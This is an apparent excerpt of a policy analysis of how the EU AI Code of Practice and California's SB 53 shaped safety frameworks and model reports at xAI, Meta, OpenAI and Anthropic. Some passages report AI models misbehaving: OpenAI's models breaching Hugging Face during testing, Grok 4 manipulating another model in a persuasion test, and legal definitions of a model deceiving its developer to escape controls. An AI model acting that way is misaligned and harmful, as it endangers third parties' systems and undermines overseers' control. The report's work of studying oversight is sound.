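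Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. METR quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model as excluding models used for research or development before they are on the market. If an incident involved an unreleased model in testing, the company could therefore argue that its duties had not yet begun. The AI Office could reply that a provider must manage the risks of a released model throughout its life, including during further tests.

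The incidents also make it harder to measure what enforcement changed. They happened within weeks of the AI Office's powers taking effect, and they would have given OpenAI and Anthropic reason to tighten security even without a regulator. If either company contracts with new outside evaluators in late 2026, the cause could be the incidents, the Commission's questions or the approaching American laws. If the Commission published the wording of a request and a company then adopted the same measure, that could help separate these causes.

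By September 2026 the Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This partly revives an idea from the first draft, which had named the AI Office as a possible independent tester. The Commission can restrict or recall a model in extreme cases, but no fine or order against a model provider under these rules is publicly known.

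Much of what signatories do to comply with the Code appears only in the frameworks and model reports they send to the AI Office. Suppose a company hired an outside evaluator for the first time in September 2025 because the Code required it, and reported the results to the AI Office but left them out of its system card. A researcher working from public documents would miss the change. If another company had used outside evaluators for years but had only now begun to name them in its system cards, the researcher might wrongly record a new practice.

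The AI Office can compare these documents from one model to the next, but signatories did not have to send them before August 2025, almost nine months after the first draft was published. Even the AI Office would have to ask companies for older internal records to find out what they changed during the drafting.

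## xAI and Meta, which answered the Code differently

Researchers can learn more from developers that had published little before the rules arrived than from early adopters, because those developers had more to change. Anthropic already had a framework in 2023, so requiring one in 2025 could make no visible difference there. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began 2025 without a framework and released its flagship model that July without a system card. Six weeks later it had published both. Meta had a framework by February 2025, but it refused to sign the Code.

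A large change is easier to date than a small one, but its cause may be no easier to identify. xAI was founded in March 2023, and a young, fast-growing company might write its first safety documents in 2025 regardless of the law.

| Date | xAI | Meta | Rules and pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Draft framework, with an update promised within three months | Frontier AI Framework | Seoul deadline |
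| May 2025 | Misses its own deadline | | |
| 9 July 2025 | Releases Grok 4 without a system card | | Final Code appears the next day |
| 18 July 2025 | | Refuses to sign the Code | |
| 31 July 2025 | Commits to the safety and security chapter only | | AI Act duties begin on 2 August |
| 20 August 2025 | Final framework and Grok 4 model card | | SB 53 before the legislature |
| 30 December 2025 | Framework revised for SB 53 | | SB 53 takes effect on 1 January |
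| 8 April 2026 | | New framework and Muse Spark safety report | |
| 30 June 2026 | Framework rewritten around the Code | | EU fines possible from 2 August |

### xAI's missed deadline and the Grok 4 release

xAI's draft framework (2025) has no printed date, but its file name gives 10 February. The draft gave example thresholds for dangerous capabilities but left the figures as "X%", and xAI promised an updated version within three months. A nearly identical draft (xAI, 2025) has 20 February in its file name and repeats the promise. The deadline was therefore 10 May or, counting from the later draft, 20 May. The next known version is from August. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported on 14 May that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the lapse. Çelebi writes that xAI released the draft at the Seoul summit in February, but the February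 summit was in Paris.

xAI released Grok 4 to paying subscribers and software developers on 9 July 2025 (xAI, *Grok 4*, 2025). Eight days later, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), Nolan described the missing system card as a break with industry practice. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

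The release didn't break any promise in xAI's draft. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", and xAI later disclosed that Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024. The Seoul pledge had no such exception. Nolan points out that its signatories, including xAI, had promised to be transparent about their models' capabilities and risk assessments.

On 31 July, The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quoted the company's reasons for signing only part of the Code. xAI said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It also objected to the copyright provisions. The final framework and the Grok 4 card both give 20 August, 18 days after the AI Act's duties began, as the date of their last update, so xAI may have posted earlier versions.

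### Four explanations for the August documents

The Seoul pledge explains why xAI published a draft in the month of the Paris summit. It doesn't explain the date of the final version, because the pledge's deadline had passed six months earlier and no new one was approaching.

The EU duties fit the timing much better. xAI committed to the safety chapter two days before the duties began and published less than three weeks afterwards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also reports tests of the versions "now available to our customers, including in the EU". Neither the Seoul pledge nor SB 53 gave xAI a reason to mention Europe, so the company probably had European regulators or customers in mind.

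But the framework's contents don't match the Code well. In the August text, xAI (2025) mentioned neither the Code nor any AI law. It covered malicious use and loss of control but had no separate category for harmful manipulation. Its security standard was meant to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", while the Code's minimum security goal also covers insiders. The Grok 4 card does include a persuasion test, in which the model tried to manipulate another model into saying a codeword and succeeded in 12 percent of games. xAI's February drafts had listed no such test, so the Code could have prompted it, but xAI may instead have copied OpenAI, which devised the game. According to the card, xAI did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, though the Code requires signatories to assess those risks.

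It isn't clear whether the card was early or late under EU law. If xAI first offered Grok 4 in the EU before 2 August, the Act's duties for that model don't apply until August 2027, and the card came almost two years early. If xAI first offered it there later, the duties already applied, and under the Code xAI had to give the AI Office a report before the model went on sale.

There is less evidence that SB 53 influenced the August documents. Senator Wiener had added the framework requirement in July, so a cautious company could have started to prepare. But xAI kept its February definition of a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which it wrote before the bill had that requirement.

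Public criticism also fits the timing, and it explains part of the card that the laws don't. In the week of the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users then found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The card includes a test of political bias, on which Grok 4 scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (significant), and a link to the instructions that xAI gives its consumer products. Political bias is not among the risks listed in the Code's safety chapter or SB 53. But xAI had dismissed criticism in May, when it missed its own deadline. That criticism drew much less attention, and xAI had no legal duties due to start within weeks.

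The EU duties most plausibly influenced when xAI published, while the July scandal influenced what it put in the card. Neither is evidence that xAI changed its testing. If Hendrycks was right, the company had already run some of the tests by the launch, and the change in August was that it published results. But the card's results describe the versions on sale in August, and xAI had altered Grok 4's instructions since the launch, so the published scores may differ from any results the company had when it released the model.

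### How xAI's framework changed after August

xAI's later revisions are easier to connect to particular rules.

| Version | Risks covered | Attackers considered in its security standard | Rule cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 drafts | Malicious use; loss of control | Non-state actors | None |
| August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Non-state actors | None |
| December 2025 | The same, plus SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Non-state actors | SB 53 |
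| June 2026 | Weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored groups | The Code's safety and security chapter |

xAI's December framework is an example of anticipatory compliance in the strict sense. In that version, dated two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) wrote that the framework complied with the California law. Much of the text was unchanged from August, but the company replaced its threshold of 100 deaths with the statute's definition, which counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also added periodic audits and a review of catastrophic risks before it uses a model widely within the company.

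SB 53 did not start xAI's practice of publishing model cards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company evaluated the model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. After the law took effect on 1 January 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reused a test of harmful requests from the original Grok 4 card. Counting cards alone would show little change before and after the law took effect.

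xAI's June 2026 framework is the one that resembles the Code. In footnotes, xAI (2026) credited the Code's safety and security chapter for the framework's terminology and the analysis behind its four risk areas. The company added harmful manipulation to those areas, adopted a "Security Goal" that includes insiders, and committed to releasing a model only if it judged the systemic risks acceptable. Because xAI named its source, these changes can be linked to the Code without relying on dates.

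The revision came eleven months after xAI agreed to sign the chapter and 33 days before the AI Office could impose fines. The duties alone had not led xAI to publish a framework like this, so the approach of enforcement is a natural explanation. xAI may also have sent the AI Office a framework based on the Code in 2025 and waited until June to publish one.

Another European investigation was under way by then. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported on 26 January that the Commission was examining whether the social network X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. The investigation could have made Musk's companies more willing to cooperate with Brussels in general, but it doesn't explain why xAI took its list of risks from the Code.

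In July 2026 xAI, by then operating as SpaceXAI, kept its next model, Grok 4.5, out of the EU at launch. *Grok 4.5 in Cursor Cuts Token Costs, EU Blocked* (Chizhik, 2026) reported that the company expected to release it there in mid-July. The company may have been finishing the report that the Code requires before a European release, but data protection law is another possible reason. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 68 delayed or withheld releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation, mainly data protection rules. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied.

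### Meta's refusal and its later safety documents

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul. On 18 July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the Code. Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two main reasons, that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and that it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also shared other businesses' concern that this over-reach would hold back frontier AI in Europe, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He did not say that Meta would stop publishing safety policies, and the company continued to publish them.

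Meta's next major set of safety documents came with its next flagship model, Muse Spark, which launched on 8 April 2026 as the successor to the Llama 4 models of April 2025. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" framework and a safety report on the new model. It later issued a report on a version of Muse Spark built for longer reasoning. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, discloses that the updated model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold in some areas before safeguards. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

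The Seoul deadline explains Meta's first framework but not the revision 14 months later. SB 53 had been in force for three months when Meta released Muse Spark, so the law probably required the model's safety report, even if Meta would have written one anyway. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It omits harmful manipulation, which is on the Code's list of risks but not SB 53's, so it is closer to SB 53. But Meta could also have chosen those areas for its own reasons.

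Meta published these documents when it had a model to launch, rather than right before a legal deadline. Meta said it had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up (Fortune, 2026). That work would have delayed a model report whatever the law required.

### Why Meta is a poor comparison group

A comparison that treats xAI as exposed to the Code and Meta as unexposed would depend heavily on Meta's release schedule. In the second half of 2025, xAI finished its framework and published cards for several models, while Meta launched no new flagship and so had less to report on. The gap in that period would look like a large effect of signing. By July 2026, both companies had revised their frameworks and published reports on new models, and most of the gap would have disappeared.

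A later copy of the European Commission's list of signatories still omits Meta, but the AI Act applies to Meta anyway because it binds any developer that sells a covered model in the EU. As METR notes, Meta must still show that it complies. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright.

SB 53 almost certainly covers both companies too. If the AI Act and SB 53 led both companies to publish more, subtracting Meta's change from xAI's would remove that shared effect and leave, at best, the extra effect of signing. The companies also chose whether to sign, so whatever led xAI to accept the safety chapter could have led it to publish more even if it hadn't signed.

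Even a clear difference between one signatory and one non-signatory would be weak evidence that signing had an effect. If signing had no effect and each company was equally likely to improve more, the signatory would still come out ahead half the time. The comparison shows only that a developer could refuse the Code and still publish a framework and detailed model reports, and that a developer could sign the safety chapter and take eleven months to publish a framework that resembled it. The successive versions of xAI's own framework are better evidence of the Code's influence.

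xAI's internal records could settle much of what remains uncertain. Dated drafts of the August framework, with its lawyers' comments, would show whether the company was working from the Code, from SB 53 or from complaints about Grok. Its test logs would show which of the results in the Grok 4 card existed before 9 July, and its sales records would show when it first offered the model in the EU.

The AI Office should have any framework and model reports xAI sent it after signing. If a framework from autumn 2025 already contained the June 2026 provisions, that would show xAI had met the Code's terms privately long before fines were possible. For Meta, the most useful record would be its explanation to the Commission of how it complies without the Code. If that explanation describes tests Meta runs for harmful manipulation, its public framework understates what it does for the EU. Dated planning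 documents for the April 2026 framework would show whether Meta began the revision because of SB 53, the AI Act or the model it was about to launch.

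## California's SB 53 from bill to law in force

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers at AI companies and about CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. For its first six months, the bill did not require developers to publish a safety framework. The Senate passed it 37–0 during that period, so developers could infer little from the vote about whether California would soon regulate their safety policies.

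The working group Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 took comments on a draft report in March and published the final version on 17 June. It recommended more transparency about risks and safeguards, a system for reporting incidents, and assessment by outsiders. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to carry out much of this, and the new text appeared on 8 July. A framework published before that date can't have been early compliance with SB 53's framework duty, because the text of that duty wasn't yet public, but it may have been a response to the working group's draft or some other pressure.

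### How the text changed over the summer

The bill changed again at a hearing on 16 July and several more times before its last amendment on 5 September. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from July and September, record the changes.

| Provision | Text of 8 July | After the July hearing | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
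| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to property | The same | Only if it causes death or injury |
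| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

A developer that prepared in August to publish its internal-use assessments would have been preparing for a duty that never took effect. The changes also help date xAI's response. The bill's threshold fell from 100 deaths to 50 at the July hearing, but xAI's August framework still used 100. xAI was therefore probably not working from the bill then, although it may have been waiting for a final text.

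The July analysis also shows the bill codifying existing practice. The committee wanted developers to disclose the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, and said such thresholds were already "ubiquitous". As examples, it quoted a Google model card and an OpenAI system card from that spring. If either company discloses its thresholds in 2026, SB 53 will not have started the practice. The committee took the bill's $100 million revenue figure from a proposal that Anthropic, one of the regulated companies, had published nine days before the hearing.

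### The rise and fall of the audit requirement

The 8 July text did not require audits. In its July analysis, the committee called this arguably the most significant difference from New York's RAISE Act, which it described as requiring them, and Wiener agreed to add an audit requirement. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether the company had substantially followed its own safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to judge compliance. The auditor would have had to send a summary to the state attorney general within 30 days.

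The committee compared a developer without outside checks to a student grading their own exam. It also accepted that few qualified auditors existed, a concern commenters on the working group's draft had raised, and chose 2030 to give the market time to grow.

The audit requirement lasted about seven weeks at most. The September analysis lists its removal first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't give the date. The committee's analysis of the 2 September text repeats, almost word for word, a numbered list of additions from the July analysis, but stops after the fifth. The sixth was audits, so they had almost certainly been removed by then. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense Calendar* (2025) lists SB 53 on 20 August among the bills awaiting a decision about their cost, and the committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) came out on 29 August.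 Legislators often amend bills at this stage, so it is the most likely point for the removal.

It is harder to establish who objected to audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The September analyses quote objections from these groups, but none mentions audits. The last three groups wrote their letter in response to the 5 September text, when they had no reason to mention audits. "Opposition concerns" may therefore refer to earlier letters or to private conversations.

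The proposed audit duty does not explain why any developer would hire auditors in 2025. It would not have begun until 2030 and was dropped within weeks, so developers had no practical reason to act on it that year. xAI committed to periodic audits in its December framework, but SB 53 as signed requires only that a company describe its internal governance and its use of third parties. xAI may have chosen audits to meet the governance requirement, or it may have had other reasons.

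### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had either signed the EU Code or a similar framework, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The letter doesn't name SB 53, but it describes the Code as already creating requirements similar to many that California was considering. The next day OpenAI (2025) published the proposal and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

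If California had agreed and OpenAI had signed the Code, a later improvement to OpenAI's risk assessments would have counted towards compliance with both EU and California rules. OpenAI would have had no separate California duty for researchers to match the improvement against. Researchers might also have had less to study, because signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office and usually don't have to publish them. Lehane's wording went further than mutual recognition normally does, because a developer would have qualified by signing the Code, with no stated requirement to follow it afterwards.

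The federal route was even looser, because a developer with an agreement like OpenAI's could have met California's requirements without publishing a framework. OpenAI's agreement was with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and covered evaluations of capabilities related to national security.

California accepted only a small part of this idea. Under the final law, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as substitutes if they are at least as strict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) describes this as a safe harbor for developers that can show they comply with the federal standard. The EU Code can't qualify because it isn't federal. The July text had no such provision, so OpenAI's letter may have helped bring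 it about, but industry groups were also pressing for changes in those weeks. If the office designates a federal standard, researchers will have the same problem that OpenAI's proposal would have created, but with that standard instead of the EU Code.

Anthropic (2025), by contrast, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendment, and wrote that its requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. If that was accurate, a comparison of these companies' practices before and after 1 January 2026 should show very little change.

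Anthropic argued that the law was still needed because, as models became more powerful, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and a legal requirement would prevent that. A before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because practices would look unchanged, and SB 53 covers nearly all the developers that could serve as a comparison group.

Supporters and opponents of the bill both had an interest in how large its effect appeared. Anthropic already published a framework and system cards, so it could expect low costs and would benefit if rivals had to do the same. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing. Chamber of Progress, however, claimed that the bill required "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation".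 If that were right, the law should have produced a lot of new work.

The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). Newsom signed it 16 days later, which left developers 94 days before it took effect.

### What developers published

The table covers the main documents from xAI, OpenAI and Meta after SB 53 was signed. "Relabelled" means that a developer presented something it already did as compliance with the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework.

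| Date | Document | Type of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No change | xAI had published model cards since August |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI, framework revised for SB 53 | Mostly relabelled, partly new | Much of the August text remained; audits and a review before wide internal use were new |
| Early February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex system card | No change | OpenAI had published system cards for years |
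| 2026 | xAI, Grok 4.20 model card | No change | Reused a test from the first Grok 4 card |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta, revised framework and Muse Spark safety report | New in part, cause unclear | Meta's first flagship model in a year |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, framework rewritten around the EU Code | New, but not because of SB 53 | xAI credited the Code |
| 9 July 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 report | No change | Continued the practice of April |

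On this evidence, Anthropic's prediction was about right. The clearest new practice linked to SB 53 is xAI's commitment to review catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company. The law requires a framework to cover that decision, and xAI cited the law. The EU Code might eventually have led xAI to the same commitment, but the June 2026 rewrite shows that xAI was willing to name the Code when following it.

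A small visible change could also mean that developers had complied before SB 53 was signed. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for OpenAI, which released a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, long before Wiener introduced the bill. The case of xAI is less clear, because the pending bill already included a requirement for transparency reports when xAI published its first model card in August 2025. The EU duties and the criticism of Grok 4 explain that card better, but the bill could also have had some influence.

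Meta's April 2026 documents are harder to classify. They appeared three months after the law took effect, but they also came with a new flagship model and a rebuilt set of AI systems.

### Duties without a clear voluntary precedent

The SB 53 provisions that best distinguish the law's effects from other influences concern information that developers give to the state or to their own staff. Companies had little reason to give this information in the same form before the law, so compliance would almost certainly be an effect of it. But outsiders can see very little of that compliance.

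| Duty | Nearest precedent | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months | Some companies shared non-public information with the federal government | Nothing; the summaries are confidential |
| Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | The EU Code's incident reports, which go to the AI Office | Anonymous totals from January 2027 |
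| An anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, with monthly updates to the person who reported | Companies' own internal procedures | Anonymous totals of whistleblower reports to the attorney general, from January 2027 |

The internal-use summaries are the most distinctive duty. In September, three business groups still objected to the quarterly schedule and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state. As with the EU Code, this opposition suggests that the duty required something new. But by replacing publication with confidential summaries, legislators removed the best public evidence of the law's effect.

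Incident reports have a different weakness, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The first annual report from the Office of Emergency Services may therefore contain no incidents. That could mean either that nothing qualified or that developers failed to report. It also would not show whether companies had set up better systems for detecting incidents, which is the change in practice that matters most here.

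The July text required developers to tell all employees about their whistleblower rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending a written one each year. The September amendments excluded contractors and limited the protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees could say whether and when they received a notice. If several companies sent their first notices in December 2025, that would be good evidence of anticipatory compliance, because the notices would describe rights that didn't exist until January.

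Some of this evidence will become easier to obtain. The law requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare unredacted versions of successive frameworks. The state could also publish how many internal-use summaries it received each quarter, and from how many companies, without revealing their contents. Those counts would at least show whether developers started submitting summaries on time.

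### The first alleged violation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, alleged that the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at that risk level. Fortune (2026) quoted the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, who called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The group was not neutral, since it had registered its support for the bill in 2025.

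OpenAI disputed the claim, and its spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident in its compliance (*OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law*, 2026, a repost of the Fortune story). *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, a short summary of the allegation, adds that OpenAI considered the safeguards unnecessary for this model. The Midas Project had already argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

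The dispute shows that SB 53 added a legal penalty for companies that break frameworks they had already published. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation but violated no frontier AI law. From January 2026, the same conduct could cost up to $1 million per violation. This change didn't require OpenAI to revise the framework, so a study that compared documents would find no effect.

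The law's good-faith exemption offers OpenAI only limited protection. It covers reasonable statements made in good faith, so it could excuse OpenAI for telling the public that it had complied, but the committee describes failing to follow the framework as a separate violation. Legislators removed an audit requirement that would also have addressed this kind of argument, because the auditor would have had to identify passages too unclear to show whether the company had complied. Even if the requirement had survived, the first audit would have been four years away.

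The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but it isn't publicly known to have taken action against any developer under SB 53. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The office could be investigating in private, or it may lack the staff to investigate. The state's Department of Justice had estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, and said it could do the work only with extra funding.

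Without public enforcement, the law's continuing effect is harder to predict. Developers who conclude that the state will not act on vague commitments have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, while those who fear enforcement have a reason to clarify their commitments or weaken them. OpenAI's next revision of the disputed passage would be useful evidence, especially if the company published the justification that SB 53 requires for material changes.

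### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

Politico reported that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed its role even though SB 53 did not require it to.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered the breach. The July 2025 text would have required developers to report a loss of control that caused damage to property or loss of it, and the committee's amendments defined property to include intangible property. Lawyers could disagree about whether breaking into a company's servers damages its property, but that question doesn't arise under the final law, which requires death or bodily injury. Legislators made the change while narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents.

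On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

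The request was a considerable change of position for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's conduct on the bill, called its new account of that support "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested more cynically that OpenAI could use the request to advertise how capable its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them.

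OpenAI was also under pressure from other states. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a coalition of 15 states demanding answers. By the time OpenAI made its request to California, it had paused some training of its latest models and begun to rewrite its safety rules because of the breach.

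California's legislature was then in the last days of its session. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's responded to Politico's questions about the proposal. No such amendment is known to have passed. OpenAI has not said whether it will monitor models during training if the law stays as it is.

If California adopts the proposal in a later session, the timing of OpenAI's monitoring will help show what prompted it. Monitoring that began in August 2026 would be a response to the breach that a later amendment codified, while monitoring that began only after a new bill appeared would look more like anticipatory compliance, although with a rule OpenAI had requested. The state could make these cases easier to tell apart by asking each developer now, before any bill exists, how it monitors models in training.

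## Anthropic's separation of its legal and voluntary policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), no other major AI company had yet explained in detail how it would comply. xAI did so 11 days later by revising its existing framework, whereas Anthropic had written a new document and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Anthropic said the new framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy would stay voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

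On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 dropped the earlier versions' implied promise to pause if safeguards fell behind.

Comparing two policies from one company avoids many of the differences that spoil comparisons between companies. Both documents come from the same managers, cover the same models and appeared within ten weeks of each other. Anthropic probably believes that a law requires the topics found only in the compliance framework, whereas it included those found only in the voluntary policy voluntarily.

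But Anthropic's lawyers may have put more into the compliance framework than the law requires. Anthropic also knew about the framework when it wrote version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, so it could have left a topic out because the framework already covered it.

### What each document covers

| Risk | Compliance framework, as Anthropic describes it | Voluntary policy, versions 3.0 and 3.4 | Rules that name the risk |
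|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Yes | SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes, by July 2026 | No | EU Code only |
| Automated AI research | Not listed as a separate risk | Yes | Neither, as a separate risk |

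In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that the February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. The policy's text supports them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Four revisions later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no threshold for radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattack.

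Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the new policy and suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins, names radiological and nuclear weapons and sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A radiological weapon could therefore kill several hundred people, well above SB 53's threshold, and still fall far short of Anthropic's.

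Anthropic's treatment of harmful manipulation is one of the clearer signs of the EU Code's influence on any developer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) names Anthropic among the developers subject to both sets of rules, but only the Code, which Anthropic has signed, covers manipulation. The December announcement doesn't list manipulation among the compliance framework's risks, while a summary of Anthropic's commitments updated on 23 July 2026 does. Either Anthropic added the category in 2026, as the date for EU fines approached, or the December announcement left it out. In both cases, Anthropic included manipulation in its compliance framework but not in its voluntary policy.

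Anthropic sets a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development, although neither SB 53 nor the Code lists automated AI research as a separate risk. Repealing either rule would probably not affect that commitment.

### A law that prevents a decline

As in the invented example, a law can matter by preventing a decline in practice. Its full effect then has two parts:

effect of the law = change in practice + decline avoided

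A before-and-after comparison does not measure cuts that a law prevented. Before SB 53, for example, Anthropic's voluntary policy covered four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Its 2026 compliance framework covered the same four, so the comparison shows no change. But the voluntary policy now covers only two. If Anthropic would have covered only those two without any law, legal requirements kept the other two covered.

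Because there are so few developers outside SB 53 to compare, researchers might estimate the avoided decline from Anthropic's voluntary policy, which shows what the company commits to when no law specifies the contents. That works only if Anthropic would have written the same policy without SB 53, and there are reasons to doubt that.

Anthropic removed those topics from its voluntary policy two months after the compliance framework took them over. It wrote in version 3.0 that it wanted to keep the policy focused on its main priorities rather than expand it "to address every obligation we face", and that it would deal with other legal requirements in separate documents. Without SB 53, there might have been no separate document, and Anthropic might have left all four weapons in the voluntary policy. In that case, SB 53 would not have prevented any decline. In December, Anthropic proposed a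 federal law under which developers would address radiological and nuclear harms, which suggests it still thought the two dropped risks deserved regulation.

A government could misjudge the effect of repealing a law if it based its estimate on the effect of adopting it. SB 53 may have added nothing to Anthropic's coverage of nuclear weapons when it took effect, but that coverage may now depend on legal requirements because Anthropic has moved it out of the voluntary policy it would keep without them. Repealing SB 53 alone would probably not end the coverage, since the Code also requires signatories to assess nuclear risks. If both rules no longer applied, Anthropic would have to decide whether to put the topic back into its voluntary policy.

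The evidence is weaker for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that the old policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", never as a formal category. Anthropic also has its own reasons to keep working on the risk. It restricts customers' use of its models in this area and vets security professionals who need fewer restrictions. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, lists cybersecurity tests separately from those Anthropic ran under its two policies. In June, Anthropic (2026) urged governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. This suggests that Anthropic did not lose interest in cyberattacks when the law stopped requiring attention to them.

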